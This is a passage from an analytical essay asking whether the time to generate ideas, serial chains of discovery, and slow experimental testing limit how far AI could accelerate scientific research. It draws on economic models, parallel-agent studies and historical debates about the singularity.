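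Bisht and colleagues would attribute AI's much better results in mathematics to how much easier it is there to find out that an idea is wrong. They also say that choosing a problem takes a different skill from solving one, and note that even in AI's best-known successes in natural science, people chose the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success. Mathematicians had done much of this work for OpenAI's model too, since an open problem is one that somebody has already found interesting and stated clearly. The agents in the two evaluations were given a goal or a research question, and had to work out for themselves what to try and whether it had worked.

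### Do ideas get harder to find?

So far the question has been whether idea time can fall. It may also rise, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, which they define as the percentage growth in some output divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. They studied individual products as well as the whole economy, because growth in the number of products across the economy could leave fewer researchers working on each one.

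The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The productivity of chip research fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

They found a similar pattern in crops. Between 1969 and 2009, research on improving corn seed rose about 23-fold, while yields only roughly doubled. Research productivity for corn fell by 9.9% a year if only research on the seed counts, and by 6.2% if research on protecting the crop from weeds and pests also counts. By the second measure, though, research productivity for cotton rose slightly.

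It is tempting to read the 18-fold increase for chips as an 18-fold increase in idea time, but there are several reasons not to.

For chips, the size and even the direction of the trend in what each researcher achieves depend on how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues count percentages, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 is as much progress as going from a billion to two billion. Over 43 years of doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grows about three-million-fold. If progress meant transistors added, each researcher would now be achieving well over 100,000 times as much as in the early 1970s. Percentages are probably the better measure, for the reason Webb gives about shrinking transistors. For corn, yields doubled while research on the seed rose 23-fold, so each researcher achieved much less whether progress is measured in percentages or bushels.

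Research productivity falls if ideas take longer to find, but also if testing takes longer or each idea brings a smaller improvement. The people Bloom and colleagues count as chip researchers include engineers who spend years getting a new manufacturing process to work, so ideas could be coming as fast as they did fifty years ago while each one takes far more work to put into practice. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work more as their numbers grow, which would lower productivity without making ideas harder to find.

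François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues against a singularity in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) on the grounds that discoveries get harder to make. He observes that science already improves itself, since scientists invent instruments and computers that help them do more science. The number of scientists and the quality of their tools have grown exponentially, but he thinks progress has been roughly linear. He explains this by saying that the founders of a field make the easy discoveries, and later researchers need exponentially more effort to have the same impact. They also have more to learn before they can contribute, and more colleagues to coordinate with.

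The chip figures give an idea of how strong this effect might be. Over about 21 doublings, the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. At that rate, a machine that did all the research twice as fast would offset the extra difficulty of about five doublings, which would take ten years at the historical pace. Continued acceleration would therefore need tools that keep improving, and whether they improve fast enough depends on how quickly returns diminish.

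As part of his evidence, Chollet wrote that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, which is hard to maintain after a single release with results on 372 open problems. Still, the release could be compatible with discoveries getting harder to make. Mathematicians had accumulated many unsolved problems, and a much faster solver may have solved the ones it could. The solved problems include 90 from a list of 500 that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics. Five more releases on that scale would finish the list if nobody added to it and the remaining problems were no harder.

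Discoveries can also make later ones easier. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release cite the one on the zeta function, and that many other results no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Chollet's argument holds only if the discoveries that close off easy opportunities outweigh those that open new ones. He gives examples of this but does not measure it.

### When a breakthrough uses up its field

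In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) try to measure the supply of ideas directly. They took the abstracts of about 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each distinct noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. They considered an idea dead if its noun then failed this test for three years in a row.

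The yearly share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The share declined after each jump. The number of nouns in active use grew towards a higher level after each breakthrough but later fell below that level, slightly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since large language models arrived in 2022, the number seems to have started bending downwards even sooner, though the researchers say they need more years of data to be sure.

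Lu and colleagues offer a different explanation from Chollet's. They think a successful breakthrough draws so many people to the same approach that the field loses the variety from which the next breakthrough would come. Of nearly 919,000 moves that authors made between branches of computer science, 54% were into AI. The keywords that papers focus on also became more concentrated after 2017, though their concentration had hardly changed in the decades before. If Lu and colleagues are right, ideas have become scarcer partly because too many people are looking in the same place, and a field could recover by protecting less popular lines of work.

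However, nouns are a crude measure of ideas. A new product name counts as an idea if enough papers mention it, while a new way of using familiar concepts may add no new noun. A field with a settled vocabulary could therefore look exhausted while its researchers were still making discoveries. Results for the most recent years are especially doubtful, because the data end in 2025 and a noun that first appeared that year had no second year in which to qualify. Lu and colleagues get similar results with noun phrases and with other ways of extracting nouns, but this doesn't show that nouns or noun phrases track ideas. And since the study counts what a whole field produces, it can't show how long one researcher needs to think of something new.

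Evidence from inside one AI company also suggests that any exhaustion hasn't yet slowed progress there. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. Ideas may still be getting harder to find, because a company can speed up by putting in more effort or testing ideas faster, even while each new idea takes longer. But the acceleration does mean that the number of new nouns in a field is a poor guide to how fast its leading laboratories are progressing.

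### In what sense idea time is fixed

The evidence doesn't support a fixed time for a new idea across all minds and fields. In Simonton's model, the time changes over a person's career, and OpenAI's spending suggests that it varies by a factor of thousands between mathematical problems.

A weaker claim may be true of people. Their brains are not getting faster, and better laboratory equipment does not obviously help them think of ways to use it. So in a field where only people have the ideas, the idea time could stay within a fairly narrow range for decades. It could also rise slowly as the easy discoveries run out, which would lower the ceiling.

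Machines produce candidate ideas almost instantly, and in mathematics they now find ones worth testing in hours. They have done much worse at inventing research methods, and there is little sign of them producing new framings on their own. The premise that a new idea takes a fixed time is therefore most plausible today for discoveries that depend on a new framing. But nobody has measured how long new framings take, and repeated failures by the models of 2026 are not evidence of a minimum time that no later model could beat.

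A new idea must take some minimum time, because every thought takes time. That minimum would limit progress in practice only if it were long. A system that needed at least an hour for each good idea could still have up to 8,760 a year. Someone who expects idea time to hold science back has to explain why the minimum would be weeks or years.

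## Can many minds working at once remove the ceiling?

The ceiling of 1/g applies to a single mind, and N minds working independently could raise it to N/g. If one researcher has 26 ideas a year, 1,000 researchers have 26,000, even though none of them thinks any faster. N could become very large if the minds are copies of a computer program.

### Delay and throughput

This objection rests on the difference between the delay before any one discovery and the rate of discovery, or throughput. In a process that runs steadily,

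number of items under way = throughput × delay.

A fixed delay therefore caps throughput only if something also caps the number of items under way.

OpenAI's attempt on about 4,000 open problems shows how much time parallel work can save. If each attempt took three hours, a single copy of the model would have needed 500 days to work through the list. With 4,000 copies running at once, the whole list would have taken three hours, although no single attempt would have been shorter.

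Overlapping the steps of discovery also raises throughput without shortening the delay. The researcher who needs two weeks to find an idea and eight to test it makes 5.2 discoveries a year alone. With four assistants who each test one idea at a time, the researcher can hand over each idea and start looking for the next, so four tests are always in progress and one finishes every two weeks. The rate rises to 26 a year, but each discovery still takes ten weeks. A fifth assistant would have nothing to do, so getting past 26 would require another person to find ideas. The argument for a ceiling on the number of discoveries therefore depends mostly on how many minds there are.

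### Ideas that must come in order

More minds help less when one idea depends on another. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), points out that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. He argues that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a long series of discoveries that would have been much harder to make in parallel.

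The serial depth of a project, D, is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Computer scientists contrast depth with work, W, the total labour in all the steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on the limits of parallel computing in AI, takes this contrast from the computer scientist Guy Blelloch. P workers do at most P years of work in a year, so the project takes at least W/P. It also takes at least D, because the steps in the chain can't overlap. If no worker sits idle while a step is ready to start, the project takes at most W/P + D.

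Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have one idea a year, and that a certain theory needs ten ideas, each building on the one before. The theory takes ten years, because the researchers can't divide the work. If they could, they would finish its ten researcher-years in under four days. Over the ten years they have 10,000 ideas, 9,990 of which don't advance the theory.

The remaining 999 researchers could each work on a different theory of the same kind, and the field would then have 1,000 theories after ten years, an average of 100 a year. Serial depth lengthens the wait for any one theory, but it doesn't reduce the number of theories as long as there are enough independent ones to work on. It does slow a field when researchers need the result of one particular sequence of steps, or when every sequence includes the same few steps.

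Most large projects contain both kinds of work. The table shows one with 1,000 researcher-years of work and a depth of ten years.

| Researchers | Work per researcher (W/P) | Shortest possible time | Longest time if nobody idles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 100 years | 110 years |
| 100 | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 10 years | 11 years |
| 10,000 | 5 weeks | 10 years | 10.1 years |

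Going from 10 researchers to 100 saves at least 80 years, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves at most one year. This is Amdahl's law again, with the chain as the part of the job that extra researchers cannot speed up.

### Finding the same thing twice

Two people can also have the same idea, and the second one adds nothing. Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2017), in *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery*, treat discovery as a version of a classic puzzle about a collector who buys coupons at random and wants a complete set. If there are M ideas to find, all equally easy, and each attempt produces one of them at random, the expected share found after T attempts is

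1 − (1 − 1/M)^T.

With 1,000 ideas to find, the first 100 attempts produce about 95 different ones. A thousand attempts produce 632, two thousand produce 865, and finding all of them takes about 7,500. These figures assume that every idea is equally easy to find. If some are easier than others, people keep finding the easy ones again, and finding all 1,000 takes more attempts.

The model is meant to explain why counts of known mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets rose quickly and then levelled off. It reproduces the levelling off but not the early acceleration, because each attempt in the model is less likely than the last to find something new. It also keeps M fixed, whereas in science one discovery often makes others possible.

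Vempaty and colleagues also found that an unreliable instrument can speed up discovery when the explorer already knows the common items, because its errors sometimes lead to rare ones. Something similar may apply to AI researchers, which currently tend to produce similar ideas. The 12 leading models whose hypotheses converged on similar meanings would do poorly as a team in the coupon collector problem. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to be able to make AI systems more varied than a human team of the same size, but they haven't done so yet.

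People reduce duplication by telling each other what they are working on, and AI agents can do the same. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft Research in which each agent announces which part of the job it is taking and settles any overlap with other agents by message. The formula above assumes that nobody does this, so it overstates how much a well-organised field loses to duplication. It fits better when many people start at the same moment from the same published results.

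### The best of many ideas

Sometimes only the best idea matters, as when engineers want the fastest program or doctors want the most effective drug. More minds then help only if one of them comes up with something better than the best idea so far, which happens less and less often.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, describe the effect with a simple formula. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent ideas is approximately

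μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. Suppose the average idea scores 100 and the standard deviation is 15. By exact calculation, the best of ten ideas scores about 123 on average, the best of 100 about 138, the best of 1,000 about 149, and the best of a million only about 173.

The researchers compared this with the results of AI agents on 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics processors and turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. On every task, the first 20 agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100 agents. The formula was accurate where scores roughly followed a normal distribution, but it overestimated the best score among many agents on some other tasks.

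The normal distribution may describe scientific ideas badly, though. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, the value of the best one rises much faster as the number of ideas grows. For example, if the chance that an idea is worth more than x falls as 1/x², having 100 times as many ideas makes the best one about ten times as valuable. A field that depends on rare breakthroughs may therefore gain a lot from extra minds even when a field that advances by small refinements does not. Nobody has good data on which distribution applies to major discoveries.

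### What happens as AI teams grow

The formula for the best of N also assumes that the agents work alone. Wang and colleagues found that ten agents who could read and post notes on a shared forum usually did better than the best of ten agents working separately. The difference was largest on tasks where lone agents rarely got far. On the proof task, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 points out of 100, while the best of ten teams of ten scored about 55. One would expect this result if the task requires a long chain of steps that no agent can complete alone, but the study did not measure the chain's length.

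Larger teams sometimes did worse. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both, and scores fell on all four when the single team grew from 64 agents to 100. *AutoScientists* (2026), which tested teams of agents on scientific experiments, similarly reports that the largest team was never the best and that, on one task, the two smallest teams beat the default team of nine.

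Zhan and colleagues did get improvements all the way to 1,024 agents. Their agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without seeing its code. One agent produced a version that passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 reached 55%, so the last eightfold increase in agents added about four percentage points. Larger teams were also faster. Eight agents needed an hour and a half to pass 30% of the tests, 32 needed an hour, and 128 did it within half an hour, so a team sixteen times as large was about three times as fast.

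Rebuilding a program suits a large team because the program has many separate parts and somebody has already shown that it can work. Research offers fewer such guarantees, but it can also benefit from a large team. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tested its own hypothesis on its own robot and could copy successful changes from the others. Adding more agent-robot pairs sharply reduced the time needed to find a good way of training the robots. Because each added agent came with its own robot, the experiment doesn't show what more agents would achieve with the same number of robots. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes more than a thousand agent sessions running at once, suggests that the supply of reliable measurements mattered more in that project than the number of agents.

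In one of these tests, which involved classifying the nodes of a network, adding a second agent helped more than doubling the time. Wang and colleagues found that agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours scored over five points more than one agent working for twelve, at the same total cost. Human science seems to work the other way round, if Yudkowsky is right that an extra decade is worth much more than extra scientists. Perhaps today's agents get stuck after a few hours, so a second agent with a different approach helps more than extra time.

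### Epoch AI's analysis of parallel research

Most economic models of automated research allow for some of these losses. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes a "stepping on toes effect", in which each extra researcher contributes less because others are already at work. Models often represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a power of 3/4, following Bloom and colleagues. Doubling the number of researchers then raises effective research effort by 68%, and a millionfold increase raises it about 32,000-fold.

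Trammell objects that this formula has no upper limit. However many researchers there are, doubling them brings the same 68%. The formula therefore implies that enough researchers could advance technology by any amount in ten minutes. He asks us to imagine trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. Engineers would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes.

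His argument starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. A country that doubles all its workers, machines and land can produce at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But writing the same paper twice is worth hardly more than writing it once, because everyone can use the first copy. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

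Trammell therefore adds a second quantity, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes everything that lets more researchers work productively at once, such as software for coordinating AI agents or a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory in parallel. Effective research effort is the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount that parallelization technology can put to use.

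Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles every month, the number who can work together productively doubles every three months, and the two numbers start out equal. After a year there are 4,096 times as many researchers, but parallelization technology lets only 16 times as many work together productively. The field then progresses as if it had only 16 times as many researchers.

Whether automated research leads to an explosion then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

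- It improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow. It then never holds research back, and the usual models give the right answer, including an explosion if they predict one.
- It improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier. There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating.

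These cases matter only if research would otherwise explode. If better AI algorithms don't produce enough extra research to make up for ideas getting harder to find, there is no explosion in Trammell's model or in the usual ones.

History gives little guidance on which case applies. Trammell thinks research has usually had too few researchers to reach the parallelization limit, so past growth rates mostly show what happens when that limit is not in force. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

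*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports a very small version of this experiment. Four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks but brought no gain on the fourth, research on training a small language model. Four agents are too few to locate a limit, and the result may depend on how the agents were organised. In the same study, progress flattened even when agents could communicate, and on at least one task a team whose agents periodically cleared their earlier work from memory did better than agents that kept it.

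Machines may coordinate better than people. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a World Team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but it lost. Yudkowsky notes that AI players could have copied their best member's skills to everyone else. He also concedes that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example. Trammell agrees that automated researchers could share their whole experience without years of training, and that switching from human to machine research might greatly increase the number who can work together. But he argues that this increase would be finite, and that research inputs could then outgrow parallelization technology again.

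Trammell identifies something that the usual models leave out, but he does not show that the omission matters in practice. Parallelization technology covers so many things that, without an independent measure of it, almost any disappointing result from a large research team could be attributed to a lack of it. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how fast it improves. He also lists ways automated research could accelerate without more researchers, including systems with better judgement about which experiments to run.

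### How deep are real chains of discovery?

Yudkowsky infers from Intel's behaviour that chip research involves long chains of discoveries that depend on earlier ones. The company was spending about 17% of its sales revenue on research, so doubling the number of researchers would have been difficult but possible. If doing so would have halved the time between generations of chips, Intel had a strong reason to do it. Its decision not to suggests that it expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones it hadn't made yet. But Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may instead have been waiting for discoveries by other people.

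Yudkowsky also has the impression that science changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite the great increase in the number of scientists. Serial depth, increasingly hard problems, and bad institutions would each explain this, and he considers bad institutions the most plausible explanation. If human scientists already work in parallel about as well as anyone could, adding millions of AI scientists would not help much. But if most of the lost progress comes from bureaucracy, or from waiting for the opponents of a new theory to retire, that loss need not affect machines.

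Florey's team had to show that penicillin worked before governments would assign many people to developing it, but after that many laboratories could work on producing it at the same time. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, argues more generally that money speeds up research most when there are several approaches to try in parallel and least when the problems have to be solved in order.

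OpenAI's October release is the best evidence for shallow chains. The model mostly made its progress in separate attempts, so hundreds of discoveries must have been within reach of existing knowledge. The papers that built on the zeta result, however, were one link further away. When a field suddenly gains many new minds, they may often solve the problems one link away quickly, after which the pace depends more on how long each further link takes.

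### Can a better mind skip links?

A faster mind can finish a chain of ideas sooner without skipping any steps. If it thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a chain of ten ideas that would take people ten years takes it about five weeks. The depth of a chain, meaning its number of steps, sets a minimum total time only if each step has a minimum time.

The steps in human thought are slow compared with a computer's. Yudkowsky cites a rule from neuroscience that the brain can take only about 100 sequential steps per second, because neurons fire no faster than that. Two weeks of non-stop thinking would then take about 120 million steps. By his figures, an ordinary processor from 2013 could do that many sequential operations in about a tenth of a second. This comparison overstates the processor's advantage, since billions of neurons can take part in each of the brain's steps. Still, it's hard to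 see why a chain of pure thought should take a machine as long as it takes us.

Extra minds can also shorten a chain by guessing ahead. Suppose each of the ten ideas in the theory settles a question with two possible answers. One researcher works on the first question. Two others start on the second straight away, each assuming a different answer to the first, and four start on the third. With 1,023 researchers, somebody is working on every question under every combination of earlier answers, and the theory is ready after one year instead of ten. But if each question has ten possible answers, this takes about 1.1 billion researchers. In Trammell's extreme example, an AI model has 10 trillion parameters, and even if each could take only two values, there would be far too many possible models to store, let alone test. Guessing ahead also requires a list of the possible answers, and a new framing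 is usually an answer nobody had thought of.

A better mind might instead find a shorter route, since the chain of discoveries that people followed doesn't rule one out. Specialists had been looking for a formula that seemed necessary to prove a result about equations with solutions in fractions, but OpenAI's model found a shorter route and proved the result without it.

Some sequences of dependent steps may have no shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* argues that some problems are inherently serial, such as predicting the later states of certain physical systems, where each state depends on the one before. If a discovery depends on such a calculation, more minds or cleverer ones can't remove the steps, though a faster computer can finish them sooner. A faster computer doesn't help when the next step depends on the result of an experiment that takes months to run.

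## When testing is the slow step

When ideas take no time to produce, the ceiling on a single line of research is 1/s, where s is the time each test takes. This ceiling now looks more relevant than the one set by idea time, because AI has made many kinds of ideas quick to produce, while most physical experiments still take months or years. Critics of the singularity were already arguing in the 1990s that slow tests would limit research.

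### The replies to Vinge in 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week email discussion followed. Hanson published the results as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

Max More, a philosopher and prominent transhumanist, was one of the commentators. He accepted that machines would one day match human intelligence, and that faster hardware would then let them think much faster than people. But they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and they would need money and the cooperation of slower minds. He thought a few such machines would change the world very little. Millions working together would bring impressively quick improvements, but he expected a surge rather than a singularity. He allowed that purely intellectual advances might face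 fewer constraints, and that physical change could also be fast if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence.

More's main historical example was the office computer. Businesses used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. This shows that the benefits of a new technology can take a long time to appear, but it is weaker evidence about how long research takes.

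Vinge referred to his earlier argument that machines would run simulations much faster than human minds can, and added that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer". He did not directly address the point about experiments.

In the email discussion, another participant suggested that laboratories might one day produce new ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that economic growth had long worked this way. There had always been far more ideas than people could use, and how fast they could absorb change had been a limit. He also pointed out that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, because the design problems had also become harder.

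If Hanson is right, a machine that only produces more ideas of the usual quality adds to a surplus. Better ideas would still help. A society that can use only ten of every thousand ideas gains a lot if someone supplies ten better ones or shows which ten to choose.

### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made More's objection the centre of *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. He imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day. He contrasts this with a scenario popular among believers in the singularity, in which the AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories that make them, and two days later receives the parts of a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

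Thinkism is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because most of the necessary data do not exist yet. Collecting them takes days, months or years, since experiments on living things run at the speed of metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the processes they imitate, but Kelly thinks researchers would still have to check them against real atoms and cells, and those checks would take as long as the real processes do.

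His claim about physicists is too strong. In 1915 Albert Einstein used general relativity to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859, so his theory passed an important test without new observations. But the theory also predicted how far the sun bends starlight, which astronomers could not check until the eclipse of 1919. A better thinker can learn more from old data, though only about questions the data bear on.

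Part of the scenario that Kelly rejected has since come true in a slower form. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, call AlphaFold the most celebrated use of AI in research. This Google DeepMind system predicts the shapes of proteins, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It saves biologists many experiments, but it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

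### More ideas than anyone can process

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth around a surplus of ideas. He treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. Each successful combination can then become an ingredient in others. A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

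Suppose a field starts with 50 useful ideas, and one pair in 50 produces another useful idea. Each useful idea earns enough money to test 50 pairs per round.

| Round | Useful ideas if researchers can test every pair | Useful ideas if they can afford 50 tests per idea |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 74 | 74 |
| 2 | 103 | 103 |
| 3 | 154 | 154 |
| 4 | 284 | 284 |
| 5 | 852 | 568 |
| 6 | 7,298 | 1,136 |
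| 7 | 532,582 | 2,272 |

For the first four rounds, there is enough money to test every new pair, so the two columns are the same. In the fifth round, there are 28,405 untested pairs but only enough money for 14,200 tests. From then on, the stock doubles each round, however many untested pairs pile up, because each idea funds 50 tests and one test in 50 succeeds. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is less our ability to generate ideas than "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

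In this example, an AI system that only proposed more pairs would not help after the fourth round. The stock would triple each round instead of doubling if the system either halved the resources needed for each test or doubled the success share by picking more promising pairs.

The limit in Weitzman's model is also looser than the one More and Kelly describe. The field can run more tests as it grows, so a shortage of testing limits its growth rate but not the number of discoveries per round. If the field were instead limited to 14,200 tests per round, it would add at most 284 ideas each round.

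Charles Jones, in a later model that lets combinations differ in quality, agrees that our ability to process them is the limit, because the number of possible combinations is practically infinite. With just 266 ingredients, each either in a recipe or out of it, there are about as many possible recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Researchers could test only a tiny fraction of them, so which ones they try matters a great deal.

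Weitzman's model only partly supports Kelly, because "processing" can mean thinking as well as laboratory work. A chemist who rules out a compound on paper has processed it, and a machine that could judge combinations without testing them would loosen the limit.

### A backlog, a drug and a proof

There is some evidence that AI is making testing the slow step. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

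Discovery can continue even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a year and test all 10. If AI lets it think of 20 and test 12, its backlog grows by 8 a year even though it tests 20% more. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and some of the extra hypotheses may not be worth testing.

Drug trials show how slow testing can be. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026, it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Even with faster thinking, researchers must wait through many months of treatment to see how a patient's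 lungs respond.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect such problems to become more common as the cost of generating hypotheses approaches zero. They point out that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Trials also need volunteers, who are in limited supply, and AI could make recruitment harder by helping doctors tailor drugs to ever smaller groups of patients, which would leave fewer suitable people for each trial. But testing doesn't always get more expensive. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

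Long trials delay each drug but do not necessarily limit how many drugs reach patients each year, because more trials could run at the same time with more patients, clinics and staff. Running more experiments at once is harder in particle physics, because only a few laboratories have the largest machines, and each machine takes years to build.

Testing can be much faster in mathematics. The local smoothing conjecture, proposed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models found a proof on 18 October 2026, and a computer-checkable version in Lean was ready the next day. Rentosertib's remaining tests will take at least a thousand times as long. Finding a proof of the conjecture took 35 years, so in this case testing was by far the faster step. Tomašev and colleagues accordingly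 expect AI to speed up science unevenly, with the fastest progress in fields where computers can check the results.

### Machines that generate and check

Suppose a machine generates candidate discoveries, tests them, keeps the ones that pass and learns from them. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse this loop in *NOVA* and prove that, under certain assumptions, the resources needed to generate enough candidates for D different discoveries grow in proportion to D^α, where α is greater than 1. The average amount needed per discovery therefore rises with D.

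This happens because the machine keeps finding the same things. If we rank the possible discoveries from easiest to hardest, and each attempt has a chance proportional to 1/j^α of generating the j-th one, then after S attempts the machine has probably found most of those with a chance above 1/S. The number of such discoveries is proportional to S^(1/α). This resembles the coupon collector's problem, but with some coupons much rarer than others.

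If α is 2, making ten times as many discoveries takes 100 times as many attempts. A machine working at constant speed therefore makes discoveries more and more slowly. If the total computing available to it doubles every year, its total number of discoveries doubles only every two years.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The chances of generating the different discoveries follow this pattern, with the same α throughout.
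- The share of candidates that are valid never falls below some minimum, and neither does the share of valid candidates that pass the test.
- The field is still far from exhausted.
- The machine follows a fixed schedule for generating candidates, or its retraining keeps pulling it back towards a fixed starting point. In the second case, no candidate's chance ever changes by more than a constant factor.

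The last assumption matters most for the singularity because it rules out a machine that keeps getting better at reaching hard discoveries. If each new version were ten times as likely as the one before to find any given hard result, costs would not have to rise in this way. Avestimehr and colleagues say their law is not universal, and that their model leaves out new conceptual framings and the time verification takes. They do not measure α for any science.

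Their analysis of imperfect tests is more relevant to test time. Suppose a test accepts every valid candidate but also 1% of the invalid ones, and that 90% of candidates are invalid. While the other 10% are all new discoveries, about 8% of what the machine accepts is wrong. Once the machine has found most of the easy discoveries, most of its valid candidates are repeats. If only 0.1% of candidates are now new discoveries, 90% of the new results it accepts are wrong. To get back to 8%, it would need a test that accepts only one in 10,000 invalid candidates. Testing may therefore have to become more careful, and often slower, as a field matures. A proof checker such as Lean largely avoids this problem because it does not accept invalid proofs.

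Avestimehr and colleagues also work out what happens when testing costs much more than generating. If a candidate costs $1 to generate and $99 to test, a budget of $100,000 pays for 1,000 candidates. Making generation free would raise this by 1%, to 1,010.

### Fewer and better experiments

The main reply to More and Kelly is that a better thinker would need fewer experiments. Choosing the right one can save years. Florey's test of penicillin on mice took one night, but it came nearly 12 years after Fleming noticed the mould, mostly because nobody had tried it sooner.

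Good design can also greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose that exactly one of a million compounds kills a bacterium. Testing them one at a time could take almost a million tests. Researchers could instead give each compound a different 20-digit binary number and prepare 20 mixtures. The first mixture would contain every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Testing the 20 mixtures would identify the compound, because its number has a 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and a 0 for each that doesn't. This works only if the compounds don't interfere with each other and the one that kills the bacterium still does so when diluted.

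Guaranteeing that you can identify one compound among a million takes at least 20 yes-or-no tests, because 19 tests have only 524,288 possible sets of results. The 20 mixtures can be tested at the same time, but the bacteria still need time to grow. A better thinker can replace a million tests with 20, but can't make a test shorter than the process it measures.

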